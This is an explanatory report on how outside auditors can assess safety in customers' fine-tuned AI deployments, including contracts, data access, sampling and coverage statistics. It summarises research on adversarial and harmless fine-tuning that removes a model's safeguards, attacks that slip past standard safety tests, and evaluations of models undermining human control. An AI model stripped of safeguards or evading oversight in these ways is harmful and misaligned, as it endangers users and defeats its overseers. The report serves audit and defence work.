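The test itself can change too. In the forum thread *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer complained that a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini had failed, although the same training data and settings had passed before. A reply said OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent a recurrence. Even if the case was unusual, an auditor should record the date of a test, and the test's version if OpenAI can supply it.

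The insurer can help by exporting its results before OpenAI shuts down tuned GPT-4.1 models in January. After that, it may be impossible to repeat the test.

For a Claude model tuned on Amazon Bedrock or a Gemini model tuned on Google's Vertex AI, an auditor needs to find out from Amazon or Google which harms, if any, that company tests for after training and who receives the result.

### How harmless training data can weaken a model

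The insurer's model could fail even though its training examples are ordinary insurance claims. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi et al., 2023) gave early evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) cites that work and gives the example of Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers.

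Egler and colleagues also saw milder effects in models they had trained for harmless purposes. One, trained on Kashmiri text, occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were not particularly helpful or coherent.

How serious that looks depends on the test. One that counts refusals would find a weakness, while one that measures whether the answers could help someone cause harm might find almost none. Fraser and colleagues also found variation between benchmarks, so an auditor comparing a tuned model with its base model should put the same questions to both and score the answers the same way.

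In a policy brief on early experiments, Stanford HAI (2024) reported that a model deliberately trained on a few harmful examples went on to accept many kinds of harmful request that the training had not included. The researchers concluded that the training had removed safeguards generally. If so, a test of only four categories may still detect the damage, because the model would probably fail in those four as well. The test is needed even when the training data is screened, because people can construct harmful data that moderation tools don't flag.

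### What an auditor loses without the training data

The standard tests use similar questions for every model. An auditor who can see how a model was trained can tailor the questions to it. Egler and colleagues measured how much this helps.

The researchers trained 13 models from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Eight reproduced published attacks, none of which existing defences had stopped, and five served harmless purposes. The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, a set of tools and told it to investigate each tuned model and score its risk from 0 to 10. For each set of tools, they ran 20 audits per model, for a total of 160 audits of the attack models and 100 of the harmless ones.

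The detection rate is the share of the 160 audits that correctly identified an attacked model. The researchers set the cut-off score so that the agent wrongly accused a harmless model in 1% of audits:

| What the agent could use | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to the base and tuned models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
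| Its own questions and the training data | 20.3% |
| Its own questions, the training data and the standard test | 35.6% |
| Its own questions, the training data and a version of the test that it could adapt | 47.7% |
| All of the above except the standard test, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 56.2% |

Letting the agent read the training data as well as question the model raised detection from 1.4% to 20.3%. Some of the attacked models seemed safe under ordinary questioning and gave harmful answers only to requests that resembled their training data. An agent that had read the data could work out which requests to try.

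The standard test alone is the closest match to what Microsoft and OpenAI do, and it missed about four in five attacks. The comparison is rough because the companies use their own questions and thresholds. Egler and colleagues didn't try combining the agent's questions with the standard test while withholding the training data, so their study has no detection rate for an auditor working under those conditions.

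With only 100 audits of harmless models, a 1% false-positive rate means one false accusation, so a single odd result can move the cut-off, and with it the detection rate, a long way. At that rate, removing the ability to run code from the most successful set of tools reduced detection from 56.2% to 4.2%. At a 5% false-positive rate, the two were almost equal, at 60.1% and 59.5%, while the standard test alone still did much worse, at 29.4%.

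Egler and colleagues had the agent audit a model ten times, using only its own questions and the training data, and then had another agent judge all ten reports. This detected 49.4% of attacks with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single audit with the same tools. A developer could run ten audits overnight without anyone reading more data.

The study is about deliberate sabotage, which is an unlikely explanation for a fault in the insurer's model. Its scoring is also somewhat harsh on the agent for an auditor's purposes. If the agent noticed that harmless training had accidentally weakened a model's safeguards and gave the model a high score, the researchers counted that as a false positive, though an auditor would want to know about the weakness.

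### Letting software read the data

An auditing agent can read training data that no person is allowed to see. OpenAI, for example, could run one on the insurer's model and give an outside auditor only the score. This would work only if the insurer's agreement permitted this use of its examples and the insurer had not deleted the training file.

The agent's written report is more sensitive than the score. Egler and colleagues told their agent to support its conclusions with evidence, and some of its reports quoted or described the training data. A report on the insurer's model might quote an insurance claim. The developer could withhold the report, but the auditor would then have the score without the reasons for it. As a compromise, the agent could choose from a fixed list of findings, such as "refuses fewer harmful requests than the base model".

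The choice of agent also affects who receives the data. The researchers used Anthropic's model to audit models trained on OpenAI's platform. This was harmless with research datasets, but the same setup would send the insurer's claims to Anthropic. The researchers' software can work with other models, and when they used OpenAI's o3 with the training data and its own questions, the detection rate fell from 20.3% to 16.6%. OpenAI could therefore keep the data on its own systems with a modest drop in detection.

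### What a passing result leaves out

The lists omit most of the harms an insurer should worry about. Microsoft's four categories don't include rejecting valid claims or giving one claimant's details to another. OpenAI tests for sensitive data, which might catch some disclosures, but it advises customers to run their own evaluations for their particular use.

Microsoft tests tuned models with Azure's built-in safety metrics. It warns customers who use these metrics directly that the metrics work best in English. The metric for hateful content covers some groups defined by gender, race or nationality, but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. Microsoft found that the automated scores often matched people's on sexual content and self-harm, but less often on violence and hate. The test for tuned models probably has the same weaknesses, so a pass is weaker evidence that an assistant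 is safe if it answers claimants in Polish.

Both companies test the tuned model before deployment, without the documents, memory and tools that the insurer may connect later. Microsoft advises customers to give a tuned model the same standing instructions they used in training, because it may perform differently with others. If Azure tests the model without the insurer's instructions, it isn't testing the model as claims staff will use it.

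Later changes don't necessarily trigger a new test. The insurer might deploy a model that passed in May, connect it to a payments system in July and rewrite its instructions in September. In October, it could still truthfully tell an auditor that the model passed Microsoft's safety evaluation.

The insurer can fill some of these gaps with Microsoft's separate evaluation tool, which sends hostile questions to a finished application and scores the answers. This tests the assistant with its instructions and documents in place. Microsoft suggests that customers share the results with auditors by giving them access to the Foundry project, but the results include the assistant's answers, which may quote claims. The insurer could run the tool on a copy of the assistant connected to invented claims, or share only the defect rate, which is the percentage of answers above a chosen severity level.

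### Pass rates a developer could share

A developer could give an auditor pass rates for all its customers' tuned models without revealing any training examples, conversations or customer names. If the rates were broken down by base model and harm category, the auditor could see whether some models lose their safeguards more easily than others. If 98% of the tuned versions of one model passed but only 80% of another's did, the auditor would have reason to examine the second.

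The auditor has to know what the developer is counting. Suppose 1,000 customers each train a model. 950 pass at the first attempt, and 40 of the other 50 pass after changing their data and trying again. (These figures are invented.) The developer could report any of these:

- 95% of models passed at the first attempt.
- 99% of customers eventually passed.
- 100% of deployed models passed, because it blocks those that fail.

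The first-attempt rate is the best measure of what fine-tuning does to the model. The 40 models that passed later are also worth checking, because while some customers will have fixed a real problem, others may have made small changes until a borderline model passed.

The companies can report only the statistics their records support. Microsoft logs only whether a model is deployable, so it could calculate an overall pass rate but probably not one for each harm. To do that, it would have to start recording the categories it already shows to customers. OpenAI could probably calculate pass rates by category from its job records, except where customers have deleted them. If customers delete failed jobs more often than successful ones, those rates will be too high.

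A failure rate reported for a small group can expose a customer. If only one Swiss insurer has fine-tuned GPT-4.1, the rate for "Swiss insurers using GPT-4.1" is that insurer's test result. The developer could combine groups until each contains, say, at least 20 customers.

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI includes pass rates in its guides to these tests. OpenAI publishes evaluation results in a public hub, where an auditor can look for figures on customers' tuned models before requesting them. The auditor should also request the thresholds and the dates of any changes to the test, because a pass rate could rise from 90% to 97% either because tuned models became safer or because the company made its test easier.

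## Getting permission from the customer when the developer cannot give it

A developer may be able to share pass rates without the insurer's permission, but it usually needs that permission before letting an auditor read the insurer's prompts. Under the usual contract, the insurer decides what happens to its data, and the developer or cloud host handles it on the insurer's instructions.

### Who can authorise access

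In data protection law, the insurer is normally the controller, the company that decides why and how to use personal data. The processor handles the data for the controller. It is OpenAI or Anthropic if the insurer buys directly from them, or AWS if the insurer uses Claude on Bedrock. If the insurer handles claims for another company, that company may be the controller, and the auditor may need its permission too.

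OpenAI's data processing addendum took effect on 1 January 2026 and was still the published version on 27 August (OpenAI, 2025). In it, OpenAI promises to process customers' personal data only to deliver its services and only on the customers' instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. An outside safety audit is not part of the service the insurer bought, so OpenAI can't show an auditor the insurer's claims just because it considers the audit worthwhile.

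Anthropic has slightly more room to argue, because its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025), still the published version on 4 August 2026, lets the processing include verifying the "quality, security, and integrity" of its services. Anthropic could say that a safety audit does this. But it has promised to follow the customer's documented instructions, and an insurer that accepted quality checks would not necessarily expect an outsider to read its claims. An auditor who is offered data on this basis should ask for Anthropic's legal reasoning in writing or, better, ask the insurer.

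Both developers also have permission to look for misuse. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024) allowed "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring". The current addendum omits those words but includes OpenAI's services agreement in the customer's instructions. In May 2025, that agreement let OpenAI use customer content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse. ConductAtlas dates the current agreement to 1 January 2026, so an auditor should check that it still contains this clause. In an undated version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers who use its Covered Models agree that Anthropic may retain their inputs and outputs and review them for safety. These clauses allow the developer's own monitoring but don't mention outside auditors.

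A developer could try to get around this by hiring the auditor. The May 2025 agreement let OpenAI share confidential information with contractors who needed it and had promised to keep it secret. An auditor who processed personal data for OpenAI would probably count as a sub-processor, a company that a processor brings in to help. OpenAI's customers have 30 days to object to a new sub-processor. Anthropic's have 15, after which Anthropic treats silence as consent, so some customers might be counted as consenting without having opened the notice. The auditor would also be working for the developer and could publish little of what it read.

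Removing claimants' names would not allow the developer to share the rest. OpenAI's addendum covers only personal data, but separate confidentiality clauses protect other business information. Anthropic's July 2025 terms for US government buyers, for example, treat all customer content as the customer's confidential information. The insurer's rules for calculating settlements would need protection even if they contained no names.

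### Customers audit their suppliers

Contractual audit rights normally let the customer inspect the supplier. Anthropic allows a customer, or an outside auditor it appoints, to check Anthropic's controls and compliance with the addendum. The two sides agree the scope and dates beforehand, the customer pays, and similar audits must normally be a year apart. That limit doesn't apply if a regulator requires an audit, which matters to regulated companies such as insurers. OpenAI allows one audit a year where data protection law requires it, but may offer a summary of existing audit reports instead if the law permits.

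The insurer could use this right to help a safety auditor, for instance by appointing the auditor to check whether Anthropic's staff can read the insurer's prompts. However, Anthropic lets customers use the results only to meet their regulatory audit requirements or to confirm compliance with the addendum, and OpenAI treats audit results as its own confidential information. The auditor would therefore need the developer's permission to publish the results. The audit also would not cover whether the insurer's assistant gives safe answers.

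Neither addendum gives the developer a matching right to inspect the insurer's systems. Suppliers do have some narrower powers:

- **OpenAI** may "test" a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT, once its builder shares it with others, according to OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November. It may also review applications that connect to ChatGPT. Neither power covers an assistant that the insurer builds on the API.
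- **Anthropic** could require customers to answer reasonable questions about their use of its services under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024). It has since replaced those terms with a version dated 17 June 2025, which ConductAtlas found still posted on 21 October 2026, so an auditor should check whether the duty remains. It would let Anthropic ask what the insurer's assistant does, but not log in and try it.
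- **Cloud hosts** such as AWS and Microsoft may review some of the prompts they keep for safety purposes. An auditor should not assume that this lets them inspect the insurer's documents or test its assistant for an outsider, and should look for such a right in the insurer's hosting contract.

OpenAI and Anthropic can suspend customers that break their rules. But an insurer that declines an audit hasn't broken a rule unless its contract requires it to accept the audit.

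### Making a request to a customer

Suppose an auditor wants to examine the insurer's claims assistant, which runs on OpenAI's platform. OpenAI can forward the request, so the auditor doesn't need to know the insurer's name until it agrees to talk. They then need to settle five things:

1. **Identify the adapted deployment.** The request should specify the project, the tuned model and its base model, the version of the instructions, and any connected documents, memory and tools. The auditor also has to establish which company can agree. Under OpenAI's May 2025 agreement, a customer's affiliates can use the same workspace, so "the insurer's account" may contain a sister company's data.
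2. **Agree whether the auditor reads data or only runs tests.** Testing with invented claims exposes much less than reading last month's conversations, although the assistant may still quote real documents. The auditor needs a separate login, because OpenAI's customers may not share one between several people. Hostile tests also need OpenAI's written permission. The May 2025 agreement barred customers from bypassing safety measures, so an auditor who tried this through the insurer's account could get the insurer suspended. OpenAI needs to know which account the auditor will use and when, but it doesn't need the questions.
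3. **Protect third parties' information.** The insurer has assured OpenAI that it may give OpenAI its claimants' data. That doesn't mean it may give the same data to an auditor. It has to check what it told claimants and what its contracts with hospitals and law firms allow. It should also disconnect any legal advice before the audit, because showing privileged material to an outsider can cost the insurer its right to keep that material out of court.
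4. **Fix what the auditor may report, and to whom.** The insurer might get the full findings, OpenAI a list of weaknesses in its model, and the public a summary. The insurer can correct facts and remove claimants' details, but the auditor should control the conclusions. They should also agree whether the auditor may warn OpenAI immediately about a serious danger. If the public summary names the insurer, OpenAI may have to approve it, because the May 2025 agreement required each side's written permission before the other made public statements about their relationship.
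5. **Obtain the host's technical cooperation.** The insurer can do some of the work itself, such as creating a separate project for the audit. OpenAI accepts settings in its own tools as customer instructions, but its addendum does not mention letters or emails. If OpenAI's staff have to do something, such as confirm which model version is running, the insurer should get OpenAI's agreement in writing. If the assistant runs on Bedrock, the insurer needs to ask AWS instead.

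### A standing clause in the sales contract

Negotiating all this for every audit would be slow. A developer could instead ask customers for permission when they sign up.

Customers already have ways to share data with developers. OpenAI's ZDR customers can choose to send it the content behind a safety alert. In the June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers can turn on a setting that lets Anthropic use their data in its products and services, including to train models. These customers agree to share data with the developer, so an audit clause would need its own terms. It should state:

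- which deployments it covers, and whether it covers new ones automatically
- whether the auditor may only run tests or may also read stored data
- who chooses the auditor, and on what grounds the customer can object
- how often audits can happen and how much notice the customer gets
- what material is off limits, such as legal advice and medical records
- who receives the findings, and when the auditor must delete its evidence
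- who pays, and who is liable if something leaks or breaks
- what the host must do to help
- how the customer can withdraw

The insurer would get an independent check that it could show to its own regulator, on terms it knew in advance. But it would also be agreeing to a report that might be used against it. If the auditor found that the assistant rejected valid claims, a claimant's lawyers might demand the report. Keeping claimants' data out of the tests would not remove that risk, so some customers would strike out the clause even if the auditor never read a conversation.

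Liability is another obstacle. With some exceptions, the May 2025 agreement capped OpenAI's total liability at what the customer had paid it in the previous 12 months. If the insurer had paid $200,000 in that period and a leak during the audit cost it $2 million, it might recover only a tenth of its loss from OpenAI, even if OpenAI were responsible. The insurer could reasonably ask for a higher limit or require the auditor to carry insurance.

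Customers usually pay when they audit OpenAI or Anthropic, so a developer that wants its customers audited should pay too, including for the time of the customers' staff. The auditor would then depend on the developer for money as well as access. If the developer could also approve each auditor, it could reject critical ones, as could an insurer with an unlimited veto. It would be fairer to allow objections only for specific reasons, such as an auditor's work for a competitor.

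The main benefit for the auditor is being able to repeat its tests. It could run them before and after the insurer connected its assistant to a payments system, even if its first report had annoyed the insurer. A clause that by default allowed only testing would keep most of this benefit and avoid many of the objections about confidentiality and privilege. The auditor could ask separately for permission to read data if a test result gave it a reason to.

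### How selection enters, and how to notice it

An auditor who relies on permission may see deployments that are safer than the rest.

If the developer chooses which customers to approach, it might pick large, well-run companies simply because they answer emails. The auditor should be suspicious of a list of willing customers that omits the total number of customers or the rule for choosing among them. Comparing the listed customers with all customers by industry, size, base model and retention arrangement would show whether the list is typical. If a third of all customers have ZDR and none of those on the list do, the developer has left out the deployments that are hardest to see. To prevent this, the developer could number every eligible deployment, let the auditor draw numbers at random, and contact the corresponding customers without revealing their identities to the auditor.

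Random selection doesn't help much if only confident customers agree. An insurer that has tested its assistant carefully has less to fear from an audit than one that rushed it into use. Many refusals are a warning sign if the customers who refused differ from those who agreed. The developer can compare the two groups' first-attempt pass rates or alert rates without naming anyone. The auditor should also count customers who agree at first but withdraw after learning what the tests involve, and publish the number of refusals with its findings, because selective consent can make deployments look safer than they are.

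A customer may also prepare a cleaned-up copy of its assistant for the auditor. A copy isn't suspicious in itself, since connecting one to invented claims may be the best way to protect real claimants. It becomes a problem if it differs from the live assistant in ways the customer doesn't disclose. An auditor might notice that the insurer created the project after receiving the request, or that the project's instructions are newer than the live assistant's. OpenAI's usage dashboard tracks API traffic by project. If the insurer presents a project as its live assistant but the dashboard shows almost no past requests, the auditor is probably looking at a copy.

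The auditor can also compare the live assistant with the copy directly. A claims handler could ask the live assistant some harmless questions while the auditor watches, and the auditor could ask the copy the same questions. They should ask each question several times, because a model's answers vary. If the live assistant regularly quotes settlement figures and the copy always refuses, the insurer needs to explain the difference.

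The insurer could avoid that comparison by cleaning up the live assistant, for example by adding stricter instructions the week before the audit and removing them the week after. So the auditor should ask for the instructions' version history at the start of the audit and again a month after it ends.

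## Stating what the audit covers, with a worked calculation

After some customers agree to tests, the auditor still has to say how many of the developer's adapted deployments the results describe. The audit's coverage is the share of these deployments that it could examine. Calculating coverage requires an inventory of all the adapted deployments, including the ones the auditor can't reach.

### Building the inventory

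The auditor and the developer first need to agree on what counts as one deployment. If the insurer uses the same fine-tuned model with one set of instructions for claims staff and another for claimants, it makes sense to count two deployments, because one could fail while the other works. They also need to set a date for the count, since customers often add and withdraw deployments.

The inventory should record separately whether the auditor can read past conversations, test the deployment, or see only safety signals, such as an alert's category and severity. This example is for an invented developer with 10,000 adapted deployments. It shows what an auditor can do through the developer:

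| Class of deployment | Number | Read conversations | Run tests | See alerts | Main barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's platform, ordinary retention, customer accepts tests | 4,500 | If the customer agrees | Yes | Yes | Contractual, for reading |
| Developer's platform, ZDR, customer accepts tests | 1,500 | No, with exceptions | Yes | Yes | Technical, for reading (no record) |
| Developer's platform, customer has not accepted tests | 1,200 | No | No | Yes | Contractual |
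| Cloud host that sends alerts to the developer | 800 | No | No | Yes | Technical |
| Cloud host that sends no alerts | 1,700 | No | No | No | Technical |
| Customer's own network | 300 | No | No | No | Technical |

The auditor can test 6,000 deployments, see only alerts from 2,000, and learn nothing about the other 2,000.

The last column helps the auditor decide whom to ask. The developer already runs the 1,200 models whose owners haven't accepted tests, so it could test them as soon as the owners agreed. For the 2,500 deployments on cloud hosts, the auditor would have to ask the host or the customer.

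Coverage depends on the claim the auditor is checking. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims. If the developer claims that its customers' models still refuse dangerous requests, the auditor can check that with tests, so coverage is 60%. If the developer claims that no customer's assistant gave dangerous help last month, the auditor needs that month's conversations, and coverage is at most 45%.

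### Who can supply the numbers

No single company can fill in the whole table. Retention terms specify who can get ZDR but not how many customers have it, so the auditor should ask each company for a dated count.

- **Developers** approve ZDR on their own platforms and can count the customers that have it. That is not the number of deployments, since ZDR may apply to only some of a customer's projects or organisations.
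- **Cloud hosts** can count the tuned models they store and the accounts that use each developer's models. AWS could also count accounts by retention setting.
- **Customers** know how many assistants they have built with their own instructions and documents. A developer may see only a stream of requests from one account.

A developer's revenue from each cloud host is a poor substitute for these counts, since one bank might spend as much as 500 small firms. No one can count the deployments built from downloaded open-weight models, so the auditor should leave them out of the total and say so.

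The developer may consider the counts commercially sensitive. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Before starting work, the auditor should get permission to publish at least the percentages.

### The calculation

Suppose the auditor draws 300 deployments at random from the 6,000 it can test and puts the same questions to each. A deployment fails if it helps with a dangerous request that the base model refuses. None of the 300 fails. (All the figures in this calculation are invented.)

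Some of the other 5,700 might still fail. If a share *p* of the 6,000 would fail the test, the chance that 300 random picks all pass is about (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. A failure rate of 1% or more would produce a clean sample less than one time in 20, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. The rule of three, a shortcut for samples with no failures, estimates this limit by dividing 3 by the sample size, which here gives 3/300 = 1%.

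The auditor has no test results for the other 4,000. The economist Charles Manski developed a way to handle missing data like this without guessing what it would show. The method is to calculate the answer for the best and worst values the missing data could take. If none of the 4,000 fails, the overall rate could be as low as 0%. If all of them fail, the upper limit is:

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 100% = **40.6%**

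The 40.6% is the highest failure rate that the test results don't rule out. It assumes that every deployment the auditor couldn't test would fail, which nobody expects, and those deployments account for nearly all of it.

Testing more of the same 6,000 would barely change the overall limit. With 3,000 clean tests instead of 300, the limit for that group falls to 0.1%, but the overall limit falls only to 40.06%.

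Reaching new deployments helps much more. Suppose 1,000 of the 4,000 would agree to tests, and the auditor tests a random 200 of those without finding a failure. The rule of three gives a limit of 1.5% for the 1,000. (An exact calculation for 200 out of 1,000 gives 1.3%, so the shortcut is slightly cautious.) The other 3,000 could still all fail:

0.6 × 1% + 0.1 × 1.5% + 0.3 × 100% = 0.6% + 0.15% + 30% = **30.75%**

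200 tests in a new group lower the limit by almost ten percentage points, while 2,700 extra tests in the old group lower it by about half a point. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore spend it on getting more customers to agree.

These results rest on several assumptions:

- **The test never misses a failure.** In the study by Egler and colleagues, a standard test caught only about one in five attacked models. If the auditor's test were that weak, the limit for the 6,000 would be 3/(300 × 0.2) = 5%, and the overall limit in the first calculation would rise from 40.6% to 43%.
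- **Every deployment counts equally.** An assistant with 100,000 conversations a month has the same weight as one with ten. If the 4,000 untested deployments handle 80% of all conversations, the auditor has no test evidence about the assistants behind most of the developer's traffic.
- **The samples are random and show what customers really use.** The calculation doesn't hold if the developer picked the 300, or if customers supplied cleaned-up copies.
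- **Both limits are correct.** Each has 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 10%. The 30.75% figure therefore has at least 90% confidence. To get 95% overall, the auditor can use 97.5% for each group, which means dividing 3.7 by the sample size instead of 3. The overall limit becomes 30.9%.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

A range of 0% to 40.6% is too wide for most decisions. The auditor can narrow it only by assuming something about the deployments it hasn't tested.

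The overall limit would be about 1% if they failed at the same rate as the others, but that assumption, though the simplest, is hard to defend. Customers often choose ZDR or a particular cloud host because their work is sensitive, and sensitive work may carry different risks. A bank might test its assistant more carefully than most companies do, but might also connect it to systems that move money. Even results for tested models may not carry over to new conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make sure they do.

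A more cautious assumption is that the untested deployments fail at no more than, say, five times the limit for the tested ones. The first calculation then becomes 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. With the extra 1,000 customers, it becomes 0.6% + 0.15% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.25%.

The auditor has to justify the choice of five. Some providers run automatic tests after fine-tuning, and the results could help. Suppose 5% of tuned models on the developer's platform fail at the first attempt, compared with 10% on a cloud host that uses the same test. The cloud host's rate is twice as high, so assuming equal rates would contradict the evidence, while a factor of five would leave some margin. The auditor could also compare the two groups' base models, industries and alert rates. Similar results would support the assumption but not prove it, because a customer's private instructions might matter more than these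 factors.

Alternatively, the auditor can leave the judgement to the reader. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether fewer than 5% of all deployments would fail. Using the first calculation, the auditor can work out how bad the untested group would have to be:

(5% − 0.6%) / 0.4 = 11%

The auditor can then write that the overall rate is below 5% unless more than 11% of the untested deployments would fail. A regulator who knows those industries may be better able than the auditor to judge whether 11% is plausible.

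Under Manski's law of decreasing credibility, stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible. The report should therefore give the worst case first, then the narrower figure with the assumption behind it.

### How financial auditors report missing evidence

Financial auditors often have to report on accounts when some of the evidence is missing. Under the international standard for this, ISA 705, they judge whether the missing evidence could hide a material error, meaning one large enough to affect readers' decisions. They also judge whether its effect could be pervasive, meaning that it isn't confined to one part of the accounts or is fundamental to understanding them.

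| What the auditor finds | What the auditor writes |
|---|---|
| Missing evidence could hide a material error, but not a pervasive one | A qualified opinion: the accounts are sound "except for" the possible effects in that area |
| Missing evidence could hide errors that are both material and pervasive | A disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |
| Enough evidence, and it shows errors that are both material and pervasive | An adverse opinion: the accounts are wrong |

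An auditor might qualify the opinion if a fire destroys the stock records of one small warehouse, but would probably have to disclaim an opinion if it destroys most of the company's records.

An AI auditor could use the same distinction. If it tested a random sample covering 9,800 of the 10,000 deployments and the other 200 were minor tools on one cloud host, an "except for" conclusion might be fair. If it couldn't test 4,000 of them, it shouldn't give an opinion on all 10,000.

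The AI auditor may still want to report the good result for the other 6,000. Under ISA 705, an auditor who disclaims an opinion on a set of accounts cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report, because the two would conflict. An AI auditor isn't bound by this rule, but it can avoid the conflict by defining the audit's subject narrowly from the start. "Tests of 6,000 deployments on the developer's platform" would be an accurate title, while "Audit of the developer's enterprise customers" would mislead readers even if the exclusions were listed deep in the report.

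ISA 705 also treats a client's refusal differently from other causes of missing evidence. If management imposes the limit, the auditor asks it to remove the limit. If management refuses, the auditor normally informs the board and looks for the evidence elsewhere. If that fails and the effects could be pervasive, the auditor resigns where that is legal and practical, and otherwise disclaims an opinion.

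If a developer could ask 1,200 customers for permission to run tests but refuses to, it is also the developer that is limiting the audit, and the auditor should report this to the developer's board.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse inferences from unjustified refusals, citing ISA 705 and its American counterpart, AS 3105. ISA 705 is more restrained. A refusal can increase an auditor's suspicion of fraud, but it leads to a qualified opinion, a disclaimer or a resignation. An adverse opinion requires evidence that something is wrong.

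### Reports that leave out a subcontractor

A closer parallel is how accountants assess a company that relies on a subcontractor, such as a payroll service that runs on AWS. In the SOC reports that cloud companies give their customers, the assessor can treat the subcontractor in two ways. With the inclusive method, the report describes the subcontractor's controls and the assessor tests them. With the carve-out method, the report names the subcontractor and its services but leaves out its controls. The report still lists the controls that the payroll service assumes AWS has, and often the controls that the payroll service's customers need.

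A safety report on Claude could carve out Bedrock in the same way:

1. **Name what is left out.** Customers can fine-tune and run Claude on Bedrock, where AWS operates the machines and Anthropic has no access.
2. **Describe what the auditor tested.** The auditor tested the base model that Anthropic delivered to AWS, on a stated date.
3. **List the assumptions.** For example, AWS runs the version that Anthropic delivered, someone tests each tuned model before use, and customers retest after connecting new tools.
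4. **Say who could check them.** AWS could provide evidence about the version and the tests, and customers could provide evidence about their tools.

A reader of the payroll report can ask for AWS's own SOC report to cover what the payroll report leaves out. For an adapted AI model, there may be no second report. An insurer's customers could then receive a base-model report based on the assumption that the insurer tested its assistant, even though nobody tested it.

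### What proposals for AI audits say about customers' deployments

Brundage and colleagues cover customers' deployments only in part. They define a developer as a company that trains a model or significantly extends its abilities, and they leave out companies that only deploy other companies' models. Hosting a service where customers do their own fine-tuning does not make a company a developer. AWS would therefore not be subject to a frontier AI audit just because the insurer tunes Claude on Bedrock, and the insurer probably wouldn't be either.

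However, Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", which is auditing a developer's most visible or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. Their examples include versions fine-tuned for specific customers and custom weights sent to a customer's own data centre. An audit of Anthropic should therefore take account of Claude Gov. It is less clear that the audit should include a model the insurer tuned itself. They also recommend separate assessments of particular deployments to complement audits of developers. Such an assessment would cover the insurer's assistant, if someone carried it out.

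An auditor at AAL-2, the second of their four assurance levels, reproduces some of the developer's tests and interviews staff, but assumes that the areas it samples represent the rest. It cannot detect problems in systems it didn't sample, so an AAL-2 audit of the invented developer could be thorough and still provide no evidence about the 4,000 deployments.

Cost also limits coverage. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate that an audit at the lowest level costs $300,000 to $600,000, so auditing all 300 sampled deployments that way would cost $90 million to $180 million. An auditor who wants broad coverage needs cheap automatic tests for most deployments and can afford to study only a few closely.

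Other proposals focus on how deeply the auditor can see into a system. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors need to be able to examine a model's weights and internal calculations, and see documents about how the developer trained and deployed it, as well as question the model and read its answers. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, so that readers can interpret the results.

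To estimate how many of the 10,000 deployments have lost their safeguards, though, an auditor would learn more from asking 300 of them simple questions than from having full access to the base model's weights.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats the ability to question a system as the minimum for an informative audit, because the answers are concrete evidence about that system. By this standard, the auditor has not audited the 2,000 deployments from which it sees only alerts. They belong with the unreached deployments in the calculation, even though the developer receives some information about them.

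### Whether embedded evaluators can reach customers' data

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much deeper access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every leading developer to give a permanent team of evaluators "employee-like access" (*Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, The Indian Express). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same (*Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Outlook India).

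Some of a developer's employees can read some customer data, but even evaluators who ask for employee-level access make an exception for sensitive customer data. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks for the same access as highly privileged employees, with exceptions to protect sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

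Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, but that customer data is "off limits". An earlier version of the story, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists customer data among the things Anthropic can redact from METR's reports.

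The difference matters because evaluators can draw conclusions from material they have read but can't publish, but not from material they never saw. An auditor who wants to rely on METR's work should ask which version is right.

OpenAI's pledge has so far produced something narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced work with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI says that the initial assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". Customers' fine-tuned models are outside that focus:

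- **Apollo Research** has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine human control during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** gets six weeks with "a handful" of models to review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that its access is not comparable to an employee's.
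- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

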